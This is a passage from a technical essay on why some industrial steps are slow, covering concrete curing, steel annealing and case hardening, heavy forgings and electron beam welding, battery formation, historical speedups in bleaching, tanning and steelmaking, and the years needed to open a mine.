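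Meta (2026) has since released an improved model, BOxCrete, together with the data behind the Rosemount mix. Baten and colleagues found that BOxCrete's typical error was 4.8 MPa across all ages and 3.7 MPa at one day. Concrete may have a strength of only 5 to 15 MPa at one day, so the model is least dependable for the first day, when speed matters most. It may also fail with slag or ash from a new source, and it does not predict durability.

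The 28-day test slows this research too, because each round of mixes depends on the results of the last. *Active learning-based Bayesian optimization in the realm of copper slag-blended cement systems* (2026) avoids this wait by optimising two-day strength and using a cautious estimate of 28-day strength. Ten rounds would then take about three weeks of curing instead of nine months.

### Curing in a factory's schedule

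Suppose a simple factory needs three pours in sequence, for the foundations, columns and floor, and the builders wait a week after each. Curing then takes three weeks, or 8% to 12% of the six to nine months that a fast Chinese project takes. Waiting 28 days each time would take up a third to nearly half of the schedule. With one-day mixes or steam-cured parts, the total falls to about three days, or less than 2%. In an industry with a half-year delay and k = 1, cutting curing time from three weeks to three days would shorten a doubling time of about a year by roughly nine days.

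## Heating, annealing and diffusion in metals and batteries

Metal parts often spend longer in a furnace than in the machines that shape them. The time depends mostly on what has to move through the metal and how far. Heat spreads through steel with a diffusivity of about 10 square millimetres per second. Hydrogen moves hundreds of times more slowly than heat, and carbon about a million times more slowly. By the thickness rule, heat crosses 10 cm of steel in 17 minutes, while carbon takes hours to get a millimetre below the surface. Lithium-ion cells also finish with slow steps, and manufacturers may be able to shorten some of them a great deal.

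### Steel sheet

Car bodies and equipment cabinets start as thin sheet, which a steel mill rolls cold to its final thickness. Cold rolling squashes the crystals, or grains, in the steel and leaves it hard and brittle. The mill then anneals the sheet, heating it to soften it. According to IspatGuru's *Annealing of Cold Rolled Steel*, new grains form and replace the squashed ones at about 550 °C, then grow by absorbing each other. California Steel Industries (2022) aims for grains about 0.025 mm across in most of its sheet.

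In batch annealing, workers stack whole coils on a base and lower a furnace over them. California Steel Industries stacks three to seven coils, each up to 1.8 m in diameter. Heating and cooling take about three days, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Continuous annealing*. A continuous line uncoils the strip, heats and cools it as it moves, and rewinds it, all in about 15 minutes, according to Eurotherm, a maker of furnace controls.

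Heating and cooling the coil takes most of the three days. In a coil 1.2 m wide, the middle is 0.6 m from either end, so heat takes about ten hours to reach it and as long again to leave. Real coils take longer because the furnace gas takes time to deliver the heat and the gaps between turns slow heat entering from the side. In a single strip 1 mm thick, heat reaches the middle in about 0.03 seconds, so the total time depends on how fast the furnace can heat the surface and how long the grains take to change.

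Batch annealing also keeps far more metal in process than continuous annealing. By Little's law, a mill that anneals a million tonnes a year in three-day batches has about 8,200 tonnes in process at any moment, or about 80 stacks of five 20-tonne coils. A continuous line with the same output holds about 30 tonnes.

Even so, the first continuous line for uncoated cold-rolled sheet opened only in 1972, at Kimitsu in Japan, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur dates the method's real development to 1982. Engineers had to learn to run wide, thin strip through a furnace and to make sheet that pressed into shape as well as batch-annealed sheet and changed as little in storage.

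Carbon caused the trouble in storage. Hot steel dissolves a little carbon, most of which separates out as iron carbide when a coil cools slowly, but strip on a continuous line cools so quickly that the carbon stays dissolved. Over the following weeks it gathers at dislocations, and the sheet stiffens and shows marks when a press stretches it. Continuous lines hold the strip at around 400 °C for a few minutes after the first cooling so that the carbon can separate. Steelmakers can also reduce the carbon to a few thousandths of a per cent and add titanium or niobium to bind what is left.

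Nitrogen has a similar effect, and aluminium binds it. Biausser, Choquet and Delaneau (2000), in *Metallurgy of rolled plate on continuous mills*, explain that continuous casting had already led steelmakers to adopt aluminium-treated steels widely. In a slowly heated coil, aluminium nitride forms just in time to give the pancake-shaped grains that press well. Strip heats too fast for this, so mills form the nitride earlier by coiling the hot-rolled steel at a higher temperature.

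A continuous line also has to keep moving, since strip that stopped in the furnace would overheat. While workers weld each coil to the next, an accumulator, a tower of rollers holding loops of spare strip, feeds the line. The accumulator illustrated by the University of Cambridge can feed it for about two minutes, which takes 400 m of spare strip at 200 m a minute. The whole 15-minute line holds 3 km of strip. Such a line is worth building only for a large and steady output. *Unitized Annealing Department System* (Matsunaga, Hirano and colleagues, 1976) describes an intermediate method at Kobe Steel that anneals loosely wound coils. Hot gas can pass between the turns of a loose coil, so heat has much less metal to cross, and the strip doesn't have to run through a furnace.

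### Case hardening

A gear needs a hard surface to resist wear and a tough core to resist breaking. Manufacturers usually get both by heating a low-carbon steel gear in a carbon-rich gas, letting carbon diffuse into the surface, and then cooling the gear rapidly. Only the carbon-rich layer, called the case, becomes very hard.

The depth of the case grows with the square root of time. A rule that the metallurgist F. E. Harris published in the 1940s gives, for 925 °C,

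depth in mm ≈ 0.64 × √(time in hours)

At 980 °C the constant rises to about 0.87.

| Case depth | Time at 925 °C | Time at 980 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 2 mm | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 mm | 40 hours | 21 hours |
| 8 mm | 6.6 days | 3.5 days |

(Harris measured depth to the point where the carbon falls to its level in the core, so the fully hard layer is shallower.)

An extra 55 °C nearly halves the time, but it also makes the grains coarser and the steel more brittle, unless the steelmaker has added elements that restrict grain growth. The gears stay in the furnace throughout, so a plant needs 16 times as much furnace space to make gears with 4 mm cases as to make gears with 1 mm cases at the same rate.

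Induction hardening avoids the diffusion step. The manufacturer uses steel that already contains enough carbon, heats only the surface with an electric coil for a few seconds, and cools it with water. The core is less tough than in a low-carbon gear and the surface is usually a little softer, so many heavily loaded gears still go through the slow diffusion process.

### Heavy forgings

Large turbine rotors and reactor vessels start as ingots. Sheffield Forgemasters, a British maker of heavy steel parts, can cast 285-tonne ingots and shape them in a 10,000-tonne press (Talamantes-Silva, 2023, *Advancing Nuclear Component Manufacturing*). An ingot that size is about 3 m across, so heat takes two and a half days to reach the centre. After forging, the company cools the steel slowly, reheats it and cools it rapidly to harden it, and then tempers it by reheating it more gently to restore toughness.

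A thick part also has to warm up slowly. If the surface of a solid cylinder of radius R warms at a steady rate β, the centre lags behind it by

ΔT = βR²/(4D)

A temperature difference of 50 °C between a rotor's surface and center produces a stress of roughly 120 megapascals, by the same formula as for silicon crystals. To keep the difference within 50 °C, the maker of a rotor 1.8 m across can heat it by only about 9 °C an hour.

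Hydrogen is slower still. Liquid steel picks it up from moisture, and cold steel can hold much less of it than hot steel. If a thick forging cools with too much hydrogen inside, the gas collects and opens small internal cracks. The maker can prevent this by holding the forging at around 650 °C while hydrogen diffuses out. These estimates use a hydrogen diffusivity of 0.02 square millimetres per second, which is about right for such steel:

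| | Vessel wall, 200 mm thick | Solid rotor, 1.8 m across |
|---|---|---|
| Heat reaches the centre | 17 minutes | About a day |
| Warming to 600 °C within the 50 °C limit | Under 2 hours | Nearly 3 days |
| Half the hydrogen diffuses out at 650 °C | About 27 hours | About a month |

Heating the rotor's ingot takes two to three days, and the slow cooling takes another three. Warming the rotor for hardening takes about four days, and tempering takes about a week, including the cooling. Together these steps take a little over two weeks if the ingot needs only one heating, or more than six weeks if the steel is also held hot for a month to let hydrogen escape. Steelmakers now avoid most of the hold by drawing hydrogen out of the liquid steel under vacuum, where stirring and bubbles bring it to the surface.

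Designers can also avoid thick sections. A reactor vessel is hollow, so its maker can forge it as rings. Some turbine makers, following the Swiss company Brown Boveri, weld rotors together from smaller forged pieces. Both designs replace some of the furnace work with welding.

### Welding a reactor vessel in a day

Welders conventionally join thick rings by filling the gap with many thin layers of molten metal. A vessel wall at least 140 mm thick can need up to 100 welding runs, and New Equipment Digest's *Electron Beam Welding* explains that welders have to preheat the steel, control its temperature between runs and stop repeatedly for inspections. Preheating slows the cooling and lets hydrogen escape from the weld.

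An electron beam can join the full thickness in one pass. It vaporises a narrow hole, called a keyhole, through the joint, and molten metal flows in behind the moving beam and freezes. Air scatters electrons, so the process needs a vacuum, and until recently that meant a chamber big enough for the whole vessel. Sheffield Forgemasters instead seals a small vacuum around the joint. Talamantes-Silva, the company's research director, says that welding a wall of comparable thickness takes about 90 passes and months of work with one kind of arc welding, about 70 passes and weeks with another, and one pass and a matter of hours with the beam.

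In a trial, Sheffield Forgemasters welded together two rings 3 m in diameter and 200 mm thick in 140 minutes. In February 2024 it completed a full-size vessel for a small modular reactor, making four welds in under 24 hours, according to its *From Months to Hours*. Four welds at 140 minutes each would take just over nine hours, so the total is believable. The company estimates that conventional methods would have taken a year.

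Independent figures suggest that the conventional welding itself would take much less than a year. Nuclear AMRC, a British research centre, joined two shells 1.8 m in diameter and 80 mm thick in one hour, and estimates that conventional welding takes about 40 hours of process time. *Electron Beam Welding*, an article by Gandy and Albert on work by the American research institute EPRI, compares a weld of the same diameter that took under an hour with seven to eight days of arc welding. Scaling the first conventional time by circumference and thickness gives about four weeks for Forgemasters' four welds. Scaling the second gives about three months, if the wall was 110 mm thick like EPRI's other test pieces. The rest of the year is presumably inspection, heat treatment, repairs and waiting. Electron beam welding may remove much of that too, since there are no layers to inspect separately. The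 large saving is therefore partly in cycle time rather than process time.

Preparing the welding equipment has taken longer than making the welds does. Gandy and Albert (2023), in *SMR Mfg. and Fabrication plus, Establishing Modular In-Chamber Electron Beam Welding Capability*, describe an American machine for welding reactor vessels like NuScale's, which need eight main welds. The project began in 2017 and planned its first full-diameter welds for November 2023. According to their later article, engineers were still commissioning the machine and were due to start welding vessel rings in 2026.

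Approval is also incomplete. Vessel makers generally follow the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 2024 Forgemasters planned to seek a "code case", which permits a method that the main code does not cover (World Nuclear News, *British company pioneers new nuclear welding technique*). A regulator then has to accept the case. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule lets nuclear plants use approved cases as alternatives to the usual standards (NRC, 2025). *Industrialising Local Vacuum Electron Beam Welding for Nuclear Applications* (Talamantes-Silva, Blackmore and Pope, 2025) describes qualification as still under way.

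Some technical questions also remain. EPRI's *Deployment of Heavy Section Electron Beam Welding (EBW) Technologies* (2023) aimed to gather evidence that welders can skip preheating, and to show how to repair and inspect the welds. It also identified a problem with the keyhole left where a circular weld ends. Welders have since learned to close the keyhole by gradually weakening the beam. Gandy and Albert's later article still lists repair, inspection and preheating as open problems. It reports that the reactor developer Kairos Power used electron beam welding on a full vessel in 2025, though for a non-nuclear test unit.

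### The first charge of a battery

After filling a lithium-ion cell with electrolyte, the liquid that carries lithium between its electrodes, the manufacturer has to wait for it to soak in. For large cells this takes 12 to 24 hours even at 40 to 60 °C, according to *Optimizing the Cell Finishing Process* (2023), a review from RWTH Aachen University. The manufacturer then charges and discharges the cell under close control, removes any gas, and stores it for up to three weeks to see whether it loses charge.

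During the first charge, known as formation, some of the electrolyte breaks down at the negative electrode and forms a film 50 to 200 nanometres thick, the solid electrolyte interphase. The film lets lithium ions through but stops most further breakdown. Manufacturers have generally charged slowly because they believe this makes the film more robust. Recipes vary and are mostly secret, but Ober and Manthiram (2025), in *Enabling fast formation for lithium-ion batteries with a localized high-concentration electrolyte*, say that a typical one uses charges of 10 to 20 hours each and takes days to weeks, including the steps in between. Each cell needs its own charging channel for all that time, so this is an occupying delay.

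A team from SLAC, a US national laboratory, and Stanford University tested how much of this time was necessary. *Data-driven analysis of battery formation reveals the role of electrode utilization* (2024) reports tests of 186 cells with 62 recipes. Using machine learning, the researchers found that the current and temperature of the first charge had the most effect on how many charging cycles a cell lasted. *Researchers discover a surprising way to jump-start battery performance* (Chui, 2024) reports that a high current cut the first charge from ten hours to 20 minutes and lengthened the cells' life by 50% on average.

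Fast charging used up about 30% of the cell's lithium, compared with 9% for the usual method, and this loss unexpectedly made the cell last longer. With less lithium in circulation, the positive electrode never fills completely, and it wears more slowly in that narrower range. Heat also lengthened the cell's life, but by making the film more robust.

The lost lithium also reduces the charge that a new cell can hold. In the worst case, where capacity falls in proportion to the remaining lithium, a fast-charged cell would start with 23% less, and a manufacturer would have to make 30% more cells for the same storage. By the Aachen review's figures, manufacturing is 20% to 25% of a battery's cost and the finishing steps are 20% to 30% of that, or 4% to 8% of the total. A capacity loss near the worst case would therefore cost more than eliminating every finishing step could save. The cells' longer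 life could still make fast charging worthwhile today, but in an industry that doubled every year, capacity now would matter more than performance in ten years.

Later work has found ways to charge quickly without losing so much lithium, but electrode thickness limits how fast the charge can be. Ober and Manthiram found that a first charge of about an hour did little harm to cells with thin electrodes. In cells with electrodes more than twice as thick, closer to those in commercial batteries, the same rate caused a severe loss of capacity within about ten cycles. Ions could not get into the thick electrode fast enough, so lithium metal built up on its surface, where it can also cause a short circuit. By the thickness rule, ions take about five times as long to cross an electrode 2.3 times as thick. A different electrolyte largely solved the problem and allowed a first cycle of two to three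 hours, including the discharge, with minimal loss. These were small laboratory cells, and the electrolyte would still have to be tested in large ones.

The film itself seems to limit formation speed less than manufacturers assumed. In simulations in *Modeling and Estimation of Solid Electrolyte Interphase during Formation in Battery Manufacturing* (2026), raising the current about tenfold cut formation time almost tenfold but made the film only three times thinner.

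Much of the old recipe appears to be habit. The Faraday Institution, a British battery research body, says manufacturers developed these steps mostly by trial and error, without a good understanding of the chemistry. Even the best voltage for ending the first charge is uncertain. The Aachen review cites a 2004 study in which stopping at 3.7 volts worked as well as stopping at 4.2, but stopping at 3.6 did not. The University of Münster's *Innovative Formation Process for Lithium Ion Batteries Reduces Energy and Time Consumption* reports that 3.6 volts was the best choice. Different materials and currents may explain the disagreement. At Aachen, a pulsed current halved the process time and using AI cut it by a further 20%, according to the trade site EVMagz. If the second cut applies to the time left after the first, the total saving is 60%.

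### The ageing store

The weeks in storage are mainly a test. A tiny metal particle or a damaged separator can create a very weak short circuit, which the manufacturer detects as a slow fall in voltage. A 50 amp-hour cell with a leak of 50 microamps loses about 0.05% of its charge in three weeks, and its voltage drops by perhaps half a millivolt. After one day the drop would be about 0.02 millivolts, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of temperature changes and of the cell's chemistry settling.

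The Aachen review describes a faster test that measures the leak directly. The manufacturer connects the cell to a very stable voltage source and measures the current needed to replace the charge that leaks away. This requires sensitive equipment for each cell under test, whereas storage requires little more than racks, so the slower storage method is often cheaper at present. The cell also has to settle before either test gives a reliable result, and it is less clear how much manufacturers can shorten the settling time.

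A factory that stores every cell for three weeks has about 6% of a year's output on its racks. The storage is a waiting delay, so in an industry with k = 1 it would add about two weeks to the doubling time even if batteries made up all of the capital, and about a day and a half if they made up 10%.

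## Bleaching, tanning and steelmaking: slow processes that became fast

Battery makers may cut weeks of storage to hours, and older industries have already made cuts of that size. In the early 18th century, Scottish merchants sent linen to Dutch bleachers in March and got it back at the end of October. By 1911 a bleacher could whiten cotton yarn in two hours. Leather and steel have similar histories. All three support the idea that a redesign can remove a delay that once looked fixed, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest, because many of those figures compare different products, or one step with a whole process.

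### From bleachfields to bleaching powder

Linen and cotton are naturally beige. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Bleaching* (1911) describes how Dutch bleachers steeped linen in lye (an alkaline solution made from ashes), soaked it in buttermilk for five or six days, and kept it wet on the grass for several months. The lye dissolved impurities, the acid in the buttermilk removed mineral deposits, and sunlight, moisture and oxygen slowly broke down the coloured compounds while the linen lay on the grass. British bleachers copied the method, alternating lye and grass five or six times over a whole summer.

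The first big time saving came from replacing sour milk with dilute sulphuric acid, which a new production method had made much cheaper. Francis Home, an Edinburgh physician, proposed the change in the 1750s. Souring had taken six to eight weeks and now took 12 to 24 hours, at least forty times faster. Bleaching as a whole only went from eight months to four, because the cloth still had to lie on the grass. But this let merchants trade with less capital because, as Little's law predicts, they had less cloth at the bleacher's at any one time. A merchant who sold 100 pieces a month would have had 800 there before the change and 400 after.

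Chlorine replaced the practice of bleaching cloth on grass. The Swedish chemist Carl Scheele discovered the gas in about 1774, and in 1785 the French chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet reported that it whitened cloth. The engineer James Watt saw Berthollet's experiments in Paris and passed the method to his father-in-law, a Glasgow bleacher. The Soft Machines blog essay *Bleach and the industrial revolution in textiles* reports that the Glasgow works had bleached 1,500 yards of linen by the end of 1787. But chlorine gas poisoned workers, its solutions did not keep, and a bleacher could easily ruin a batch. In 1799 Charles Tennant of Glasgow patented bleaching powder, made by absorbing chlorine in slaked lime. Bleachers could store the powder and measure it out.

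The main bleaching agent in the powder is calcium hypochlorite. Carbon dioxide from the air converts it into hypochlorous acid:

Ca(OCl)₂ + CO₂ + H₂O → CaCO₃ + 2 HOCl

Hypochlorous acid destroys colour by oxidation, as sun and air do, but a vat of solution holds far more oxidiser than damp cloth gets in a summer's day. It also attacks the fibre, and too strong a solution turns cellulose into oxycellulose, which takes dye unevenly and eventually weakens the cloth. Any acid left after the last wash weakens the cloth too. Bleachers learned to limit the damage with weak solutions and thorough washing, and Encyclopedia Britannica cites experiments in which carefully bleached cotton was sometimes stronger than unbleached cotton. Chemical bleaching could therefore be both fast and safe for the cloth, but it required tighter control than bleaching on grass.

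By 1911, whitening was no longer the longest step in bleaching. Cotton yarn spent six to eight hours boiling in alkali, up to two hours in bleaching solution and half an hour in acid. Woven cotton took at least two days because bleachers also had to remove the starch that weavers had used to stiffen the threads. Linen still took much longer because impurities make up 20% or more of its weight, compared with about 5% for cotton. The popular comparison of months with hours is between old linen and new cotton.

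Flax takes about a hundred days to grow, and chlorine did not shorten that. According to *Fine Linen for America*, the old methods then needed about thirty weeks from pulling the flax to delivering finished goods, including several weeks of retting, in which workers soaked the plants until the fibres rotted loose. Thirty weeks is less than the eight months that bleaching alone once took, so the figure must assume a quicker bleach.

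Chlorine bleaching took about two decades to become widespread. In 1795 it was still not clear that the new methods were cheaper, especially for linen. But the article *Bleaching* in the 1810 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica describes the ancient system as "entirely overturned" in about twenty years.

### Oak bark, extracts and chrome

Tanning turns skin into leather by linking its fibres of collagen, a protein, so that they no longer rot. For centuries European tanners layered heavy hides with crushed oak bark in pits of water and left them for 6 to 12 months, according to Falcão and Araújo (2018), in *Vegetable Tannins Used in the Manufacture of Historic Leathers*. Leather Dictionary's *Tanning leather* gives 15 months or longer. The active compounds, tannins, are large molecules that move slowly through the hide, and they bind to the collagen they meet. The outer layers therefore have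 to take up their share before any tannin can reach the middle. If binding is quick, the time to tan a hide from both sides is roughly

t ≈ N × L²/(2DC)

where L is half the thickness, D the diffusivity of the tannin, C its concentration in the liquid, and N the amount each unit of hide has to bind. N is large, since finished leather contains tannin equal to 15% to 40% of the skin's dry weight.

Thin skins tanned faster than thick hides because tanning time scales with L², the square of the thickness. A goatskin about 1 mm thick should tan 25 times as fast as a 5 mm ox hide, taking one to two weeks instead of 6 to 12 months. Tanners in southern Europe sewed small skins into bags, filled them with water and tanning material, and shook them in more of the same liquid. This took two to three weeks, close to the prediction.

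Raising C gave the next big saving. Bark releases its tannin slowly, so the liquid in a pit stayed weak. In the 1850s, factories around Lyon were extracting tannin to dye silk black, and when fashion changed they needed new customers. Pizzi (2019), in *Tannins*, describes how they persuaded tanners to add the extract directly to the pits. Tanning time fell from 12 months to 28 days, with a hide spending one day in each of 28 pits. The tanner starts with weak liquid because strong liquid can seal the surface before the middle has tanned. Vegetable tanners later cut the time to about 24 hours by adopting rotating drums, which flex the hides and keep fresh liquid moving over them.

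Chrome tanning uses chromium salts instead of tannins. Chromium links collagen at different sites, and much less of it is needed. Tanning 100 kg of prepared hide takes 1.5 to 2 kg of chromium oxide, compared with 17 to 25 kg of pure tannin (Reich and Meyer, 2021, *Ecological aspects of important tanning processes*). The tanner can also delay the binding by starting with an acid bath, in which chromium salts move into the skin without attaching to it much, and then making the bath less acidic so that they bind throughout.

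*The development of chrome free chestnut and Tetrakis Hydroxymethyl Phosphonium Sulfate based Eco-benign combination tanning system* gives a chrome tanning recipe in which the chromium soaks in for an hour, adjusting the acidity takes 45 minutes, and the leather spends another two hours with added water. Workers then leave the leather in a pile overnight. Its recipe for chestnut extract takes three and a half hours, slightly less than the chrome steps before piling. Both recipes are for thin leather, about 1.1 mm after shaving, and a thick sole would take much longer.

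Chrome tanning's success therefore owes a lot to the leather it produces. The EU's reference document *Tanning of Hides and Skins* (2013) notes that vegetable-tanned leather is less flexible and less resistant to heat than chrome leather, although craftsmen can tool and burnish it in ways that do not work on chrome leather. It estimates that 80% to 90% of the world's tanneries use chromium.

Chrome tanning took about sixty years to become dominant. An American chemist patented a chrome process in 1884, and tanneries began using it before 1900. Leather Dictionary dates chrome's dominance from then, but Pizzi places its strong gains after the Second World War, when synthetic soles were also taking customers from vegetable tanners. The later date is more convincing, because Reich and Meyer report that plant-extract makers produced twice as much in the 1950s as they do now.

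Tanning is now a small part of making leather. Before tanning, workers soak the hides, remove the hair with lime and sulphide, and treat the hides with enzymes. After tanning, they press, shave, retan, dye, oil, dry and coat the leather. The whole sequence takes at least a few days, and Reich and Meyer describe its basic operations as unchanged over the centuries. Leather also requires raising an animal, and a cow's pregnancy still lasts about nine months.

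### Steel, where a slower process won

In the 18th century, steelmakers used the cementation process, in which they packed bars of wrought iron in charcoal and heated them for a week or more while carbon diffused into the solid metal. The rule for case hardening implies that carbon takes three and a half days at 980 °C to reach the middle of a 16 mm bar, and heating and cooling the furnace took additional time. By 1860, Sheffield had 250 cementation furnaces with a total capacity of 80,000 tons a year, an average of 320 tons each.

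Henry Bessemer patented a much faster process in 1856. Molten iron from a blast furnace contains too much carbon, and Bessemer blew air through it to burn off the excess. The burning also kept the metal hot, so the converter needed no fuel. The air bubbles stirred the liquid and reached all of it, so carbon no longer had to diffuse slowly through a solid. A converter could treat three to five tons in 10 to 20 minutes. At one five-ton batch an hour, it would match a cementation furnace's yearly output in under three days.

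Comparing cementation's week with the 20 minutes of Bessemer's converter is misleading because the two processes did different jobs. Cementation added carbon to already refined iron, producing hard steel for tools and springs. Bessemer's converter did the refining and produced a milder steel, mostly for railway rails. Refining a similar amount of iron the older way took at least a full day of heating and stirring, so the like-for-like gain was around a hundredfold.

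Bessemer's process was fast from the start, but the steel was poor. The first licensees could not make usable metal, and Bessemer bought their licences back. The metallurgist Robert Mushet solved the problem by burning out nearly all the carbon, then adding back a measured amount together with manganese. Commercial production began in Sheffield in 1858, and by 1877 eleven American mills had licences, so wide use took about twenty years. Iron rich in phosphorus remained unusable until 1878, when Sidney Gilchrist Thomas patented a converter lining that helped remove the phosphorus.

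By then steelmakers were increasingly using a slower process, the open-hearth furnace, in which hot gas passes over a shallow bath of metal and a batch takes 10 to 12 hours. This gave workers time to test the steel and correct its composition, which a 20-minute blow hardly allowed. Air blown through a converter also left nitrogen in the steel, which made it brittle and unsuitable for many structures. An open hearth could melt large amounts of scrap, whereas a converter could take little because its only heat came from burning impurities. By 1895 a British trade journal was calling the Bessemer process "semi-moribund". Some historians blame its decline on a lack of investment and trained staff rather than the process itself, but the differences in quality and scrap use would have favoured the open hearth anyway.

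The open hearth also made up for some of its slowness with size. In round numbers, a 100-ton furnace with a ten-hour cycle makes ten tons an hour, half as much as a ten-ton converter blown twice an hour.

An industry in a hurry probably wouldn't have chosen differently just to avoid the wait. If industry doubled every year, steel that arrived ten hours sooner would be worth only 0.08% more. Slower refining also occupies furnaces for longer, so more of them are needed. Their cost could matter, but the buyer would still have to weigh it against brittle steel and wasted scrap.

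Fast refining returned once engineers had solved the quality problem. Bessemer had known that pure oxygen would work better than air, but nobody could make enough of it cheaply. In 1952 the Austrian company VOEST began commercial production with oxygen converters, which blow nearly pure oxygen onto the molten iron. Because the gas contains so little nitrogen, less nitrogen gets into the steel and less heat is wasted, so the converter can melt more scrap. A modern converter treats up to 400 tons in under 40 minutes. By 1970 oxygen converters were making half the world's steel.

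The other steps in making sheet steel still took days. Coal spends most of a day in a coke oven, ore takes six to eight hours to pass through a blast furnace, and batch annealing a coil took another three days. Replacing the open hearth with an oxygen converter therefore cut the total time by only about a tenth, far less than continuous annealing later did.

### A new mechanism, or the old one with a better supply?

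| Step | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring linen | 6–8 weeks | 12–24 hours | Sulphuric acid for sour milk |
| Whitening | Months, for linen | 1½–2 hours, for cotton yarn | Hypochlorite for sun and air |
| Tanning heavy hides | Up to 12 months | 28 days | Extract for bark |
| Vegetable tanning | 28 days | About 24 hours | Drums for pits |
| Refining iron | At least a day | 10–20 minutes | Air blown through the metal |
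| Refining iron, after the open hearth | 10–12 hours | Under 40 minutes | Oxygen blown onto the metal |

Large reductions in process time do not always require a new mechanism. Chlorine bleaching and the Bessemer converter did more or less depend on one. But vegetable tanning became hundreds of times faster with the same kind of molecule binding to the same protein, and the oxygen converter is Bessemer's idea with a purer gas.

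Each change can be described as a faster way to deliver the active ingredient, whether acid, oxidiser, tannin or oxygen. The reactions themselves could already go quickly. None of the gains came simply from running the old step hotter, as one would expect if heat also speeds up the damage. If this description is right, steps limited by the supply of a substance should be easier to shorten than steps limited by something else, such as the stress a hot crystal can bear, though three industries are not much evidence for a general rule.

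### The processes that stayed slow

The larger problem is that historians write about bleaching, tanning and steelmaking because they changed so much. They seldom write about the durations of processes that take as long now as they did in 1800, so the well-known examples make redesign look more reliable than it is.

Some processes have changed little. Cheesemakers still age Parmesan for at least a year, and Scotch whisky must by law spend three years in the cask. Lithium producers still wait a year or more for the sun to concentrate brine in ponds, although newer extraction methods may avoid this. In the late 1970s, Kayex aimed to pull silicon crystals at close to the maximum speed that engineers calculated in 2019.

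These examples are not a fair sample either, since law and taste discourage faster methods for the cheese and the whisky. A better test would list every slow step in some industry at an early date and follow each one, including those that nobody managed to speed up. Without that, the record supports the claim that redesign sometimes removes a delay of months, but we can't reliably estimate how often.

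### From invention to wide use

Where wide use can be dated, it came about twenty years after the invention for chlorine, Bessemer steel and oxygen converters, and about sixty for chrome tanning. Part of that time has to do with slow growth. If every new plant uses the new process and no old plant closes, the share of capacity using it after t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

If all new plants use the new process and no old ones close, the process takes 23 years to reach half of capacity in an industry growing 3% a year. In an industry that doubles every year, it reaches half in one year and seven eighths in three. Owners did close old plants, so slow growth does not fully explain the twenty years, but fast growth would shorten the time a new method takes to spread.

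Fast growth would not by itself shorten the time it takes to make an invention usable. That time was two years for Bessemer steel, about four for the oxygen converter after Robert Durrer's experiments in 1948, and 14 for chlorine bleaching, from Berthollet's paper to Tennant's powder. More researchers might have found the answers sooner, but they would still have had to run each trial and inspect the result. An industry that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in four years and about 16,000-fold in 14, all while using the old process.

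## Opening a mine

A mine takes much longer to open than a factory. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), a study by the data company S&P Global, gives an average of 16 years from discovering a deposit to producing from it. The International Energy Agency's 2021 figure was more than 16 years (cited in Industrial Info Resources, 2021). The trade magazine Modern Mining (2026) gives 17 years for copper. Construction takes only two or three of those years.

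### Where the years go

The 16-year average includes 29 mines that have not opened yet, which Manalo expects to take nearly 30 years. The 203 mines already operating took 14 years on average. The investment site Crux Investor breaks down a slightly different S&P average of 16.3 years.

| Stage | Average time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | 12.3 years | Drilling, estimating the ore, designing the mine, some permits |
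| Between feasibility study and construction | 1.7 years | Raising money, construction permits |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 years | Shafts, tunnels, removing waste rock, building the plant |

The ramp-up to full output comes after all this.

Exploration is partly a physical process, because geologists have to drill to find out how much ore there is. In the second quarter of 2026, 17 rigs at Odyssey, an underground gold mine in Quebec, drilled 42,743 m, or about 28 m a day each, according to its owner, Agnico Eagle (2026). Nine surface rigs at the company's Detour Lake mine in Ontario averaged 64 m a day. At these rates, a 1,000 m hole takes two to five weeks. Geologists need the results of one round of drilling before they can place the next holes, so adding rigs speeds up exploration only up to a point, but even ten rounds of 1,000 m holes would take no more than a year.

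Much of the remaining time seems to be spent waiting for money and permits. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines opened 12 years after its feasibility studies ended, because it kept changing owners and had trouble raising capital. Manalo (2023) puts permitting at seven to ten years in the US and about two in Canada and Australia.

S&P also reports that lead times have grown. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Part of this increase probably comes from how S&P chooses its mines. The 2026 study covers only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. This distorts later periods less, and lead times still rose from 12.7 years for 2005–2009 to 17.9 for 2020–2023. Manalo (2024) attributes that rise to slower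 exploration, studies, permits and financing, and does not mention slower construction.

### Sinking a deep shaft

To sink a shaft, a crew drills holes in the floor, blasts the rock, hoists it out, lines the walls and starts again. All the digging happens at the bottom, where only so many people and machines fit. Sinking two shafts at once doesn't get either one to the ore any sooner.

Crews used to sink shafts faster than they do now. According to CIM Magazine's *Record-breaking Ukrainian shaft sinking crew* (2008), typical rates reached 90 to 110 m a month between 1940 and 1970, and a Ukrainian crew sank 401 m in May 1969. A contractor quoted in Modern Mining (2023) calls a recent month of 105 m "truly exceptional". The contractor explains that the industry gave up the dangerous practice of having teams work one above another. If machines did all the work, nobody would be at risk, though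 a falling rock could still wreck the equipment below.

Odyssey is a good example of a deep shaft. Agnico Eagle's project schedule shows construction of the headframe, the tower that holds the hoisting gear, in 2021 and 2022, and the start of sinking in early 2023. The shaft reached 1,586 m on 9 July 2026, so it advanced about 40 m a month, or 1.3 m a day. The company still has to install the hoist, a crusher and a loading station before it can lift ore, which it plans to do from the second quarter of 2027. The project will then have taken about six years, including nearly three and a half of sinking. At 100 m a month, sinking would have taken 16 months and the whole project about four years. (The company plans to add the last 284 m between 2029 and 2031, while the mine is producing.)

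Agnico Eagle started mining before the shaft was ready by digging a sloping tunnel, or ramp, to shallower ore. It began the ramp in autumn 2020 and was producing from that ore by March 2023. The ramp had reached a depth of 1,190 m by the end of June 2026. A ramp is several times longer than a shaft to the same depth, and trucks use more energy than a hoist, but miners can start work on each level as the ramp reaches it.

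A ramp can also speed up construction of the shaft. If miners can already reach the bottom of the planned shaft, they can drill a narrow hole upwards and then widen it, letting the broken rock fall out below. Engineers at the Onaping Depth project in Ontario made two sections of a shaft this way, 460 m and 290 m long. With access at several depths, crews could work on several sections at once.

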